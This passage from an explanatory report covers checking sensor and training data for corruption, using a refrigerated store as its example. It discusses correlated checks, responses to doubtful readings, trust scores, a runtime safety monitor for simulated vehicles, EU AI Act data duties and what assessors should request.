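| At least one check flags it | 990 | About 19,880 | 99% | 5% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the first rule requires about 908 hours of work and the second about 76, but the second misses 90 more errors. Running the second check only on records that the first has flagged gives the same result as the second rule, so a resource-intensive check needs to cover only 10,890 records instead of a million.

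#### Checks that share a baseline

Two checks that use the same past readings tend to make the same mistakes. If both baselines come from last January's data, both checks will flag a genuine warm reading in July. Suppose the second check flags half of the sound records and 95% of the corrupted records that the first flagged. Both checks then flag 855 corrupted records and 4,995 sound ones, so requiring both flags raises precision only to 15%.

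The team can measure this overlap. Two independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, should both flag about 100 of the 999,000 sound records, so 4,995 shared false positives are a clear sign that the checks are not independent.

If the baseline contains an error, both checks will accept new readings with the same error, and held-out data from the same sensor will look sound. The overlap in false alarms won't reveal the problem. To test for it, the team has to plant errors in the baseline data as well and rebuild the checks from that data. A second check that uses other evidence, such as a separately calibrated thermometer, is the better solution.

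### Choosing a response

Gopinath and colleagues argue that the practical question is whether the evidence supports a specific action under stated conditions. That seems right, because the same doubtful reading can justify one action but be far too weak to justify another. The store has at least six options.

| Response | What the store does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Uses the reading and logs the alarm | The reading may be false |
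| Down-weight | Gives it less influence than other readings | A steady error still shifts the result |
| Quarantine | Keeps it out of decisions and training until someone has checked it | Rare but genuine readings go missing |
| Abstain | Gives no verdict on the goods | The goods still need a decision |
| Fall back | Switches to a separate probe or a simpler rule | The fallback may share the fault |
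| Ask a person | Sends someone with a calibrated thermometer | Too many requests, or a slow answer |

Down-weighting suits noisy readings better than biased ones. If the sensor reads 4.1 °C and a correct thermometer reads 7.1 °C, giving the sensor a weight of 20% and the thermometer 80% yields an estimate of 6.5 °C, which is above the 5 °C limit but 0.6 °C too low. If the sensor's weight were 80%, the estimate would be 4.7 °C and the store would keep selling spoiled goods.

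At 8% precision, deleting every flagged record would discard 9,990 sound records to remove 900 bad ones. Inspecting the flagged records may still be worthwhile if inspection is cheap. At €10 per inspection, checking all 10,890 costs €121 per corrupted record found, which is worth paying when one hidden warm spell can ruin a pallet of fish. A cost comparison like this should set the alarm limit, because the precision needed depends on the response.

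A system that abstains or falls back needs something else to take over. Pilots take over when the redesigned 737 MAX disables MCAS. At the store, running the compressor at full power whenever the sensor looks doubtful could freeze the lettuce. The team should rehearse the fallback with the suspect sensor disconnected, because a supposedly separate probe may use the same controller.

Referring a problem to a person works only if the message contains enough information to act on. "Anomaly score 0.93" isn't enough. A better message would give the two conflicting readings, when they began to differ, what the software has done and what to measure next. Gopinath and colleagues want operators to be able to see when a system rejects data or activates a fallback, and on what evidence. A team should include real staff in its planted-error test to find out how they interpret this evidence and how long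 they take to respond.

### Trust scores

Some systems reduce several quality measures to one number, often called a *trust score*, and accept records above a cut-off. A simple version is a weighted average:

T = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_nq_n

where each q is a measure between 0 and 1, such as completeness or timeliness, and the weights sum to 1. This is convenient when thousands of sensors share data. But a thermometer that reads 3 °C too low and reports punctually every hour gets full marks for both measures. An average can also hide a serious fault behind several good results.

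The strongest reported figure is the correlation of −0.95 mentioned earlier, between a trust score and the prediction error under added noise. Gopinath and colleagues attribute it to a 2022 evaluation by Byabazaire, O'Hare and Delaney. A correlation of −1 would mean that all the points lay on a falling straight line, so the score closely tracked the damage from noise.

Gopinath and colleagues point out that the score is itself built from data-quality measures, so the result doesn't establish an independent effect on people's trust or on the system as a whole. An invented example gives a mathematical reason for caution as well. If the score is 1 − s/2, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in °C, and the sensor also has a fixed error of 3 °C, the root-mean-square error is √(s² + 3²).

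| Noise s | Score | Error from noise alone | Error with a 3 °C offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 °C | 0.90 | 0.20 °C | 3.01 °C |
| 0.5 °C | 0.75 | 0.50 °C | 3.04 °C |
| 1.0 °C | 0.50 | 1.00 °C | 3.16 °C |
| 1.5 °C | 0.25 | 1.50 °C | 3.35 °C |

The score's correlation with the error is −1 in the third column and still −0.98 in the fourth, where a record with a score of 0.90 is wrong by 3 °C. A strong negative correlation means only that the error tends to fall as the score rises in the test, so a record with a good score can still have a large error.

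A team that wants to use a score should check whether it drops for each kind of planted error, and whether its threshold leads to better decisions. Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin did something close to the second check by examining how the acceptance threshold for training data affected prediction accuracy. In another reviewed study, on power companies, the researcher proposed thresholds without calibrating them on data.

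### Monitoring safety directly

An unfamiliar or faulty input doesn't always lead to harm, so a system can also monitor for the outcome it has to avoid. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrated this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They gave the controller unfamiliar inputs by changing the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the likelihood of the cart's movements dropped sharply, but the pole stayed up.

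Their monitor predicts a vehicle's next five positions from its last five. It then calculates a safety margin, the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the minimum allowed distance. For the store, the margin might be 5 °C minus the highest temperature predicted for the next six hours.

Predictions can be wrong, so the monitor raises an alarm when the margin is smaller than an allowance C. It sets C from its own past errors, as the value that a share 1 − δ_t of them did not exceed, and adjusts δ_t after each step:

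δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the target failure rate, e_t is 1 if the latest allowance was too small and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Lin and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each failure lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which tends to enlarge the allowance, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one allowance in ten fails, regardless of the inputs.

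This method is called *adaptive conformal prediction*. Its proven guarantee covers the long-run average, not a particular moment such as a sharp corner. With these settings, the allowance is guaranteed to be large enough at least 79.5% of the time over 200 steps and at least 89% over 2,000.

The monitor also retrains its predictor on cases the predictor got badly wrong. The researchers tested each part in simulation, first with a small car that steers along a corridor using 21 laser beams, then with a racing car among other vehicles. Each cell gives recall, the share of safety violations predicted, followed by precision.

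| Disturbance | Prediction alone | With the allowance | With allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser beams missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Noise added to the laser distances | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Up to five other cars, instead of one | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

With five beams missing, the full monitor also warned earlier, on average 4.75 steps ahead out of a possible five, compared with 2.91 for prediction alone. However, the researchers had retrained the predictor for these disturbances. The middle column is a better guide to how the monitor performs when a disturbance is new to the system, and there it missed 44% of violations when beams were missing.

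The main limitation is that Lin and colleagues assumed the monitor had error-free knowledge of the car's position and speed, the map and the obstacles. The missing beams misled the controller that steered the car but did not affect the monitor. A monitor that predicted the store's temperature from the drifted sensor would calculate a safe margin even as the goods spoiled. Direct monitoring can avoid alarms about unusual but harmless inputs, but it needs at least one trustworthy measurement of the quantity that matters, such as a reading from a calibrated probe inside a box of goods.

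### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of *high-risk* AI systems, which include systems for certain uses listed in Annex III and certain systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. A monitor for one refrigerated store probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Two of the Act's articles deal with false data.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, which includes the 2026 changes, requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant to its purpose and sufficiently representative of the conditions in which it will be used. The data must also be complete and free of errors, but only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's plain-language summary omits that qualification, which makes the duty sound absolute. Providers must also examine the data's origin, likely biases and gaps, and their own assumptions about what the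 data measure. That last duty is relevant to cases like the health algorithm, whose developers used cost as a measure of illness. If a system doesn't learn from data, these rules apply only to its test data.

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers the system itself, including its behaviour in use, and requires it to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It mentions redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Providers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs become future inputs. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate, but providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

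None of these duties applies yet. The requirements for Annex III systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for Annex I systems. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

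The amendment also lets some systems that meet the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Article 15's other requirements still apply, so a provider would have to deal with a sensor that drifts even if nobody attacked it.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor may be a regulator, a customer or a colleague from another department. All of them need evidence specific enough for someone else to repeat the test or check the original records.

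| Ask for | Don't settle for |
|---|---|
| Detection rate, delay and harm for each kind and size of planted error, with the number of separate faults | One average accuracy figure |
| False alarms per week on recent real data, and the staff time available to review them | Precision from a test in which half the records were corrupted |
| The source and dates of every baseline, and how often the checks wrongly flag the same sound records | The number of checks |
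| A dated comparison with an independent reference | Agreement among sensors from the same batch |
| The attempts of a tester who knew the checks | Results on the developer's own list of errors |
| Logs of real alarms, including who responded, how fast and what they found | A written procedure |
| A rehearsal of the fallback with the suspect source disconnected | A diagram of the fallback |

The logs are especially worth checking because they may not match the test results. If the test with planted errors gives an estimated precision of 89% but employees dismissed 95 of the last 100 alarms, either corruption is rarer than the team assumed, the checks overlap, or the employees are dismissing real faults. Rechecking a sample of the dismissed alarms against an independent source would help distinguish these explanations.

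Test results also go out of date. Gopinath and colleagues propose updating the evidence after each incident, correction or retraining, though they note that nobody has validated their proposals in deployed systems. At the store, replacing the sensor, changing the set point or rebuilding the baseline would each be a reason to plant the errors again.
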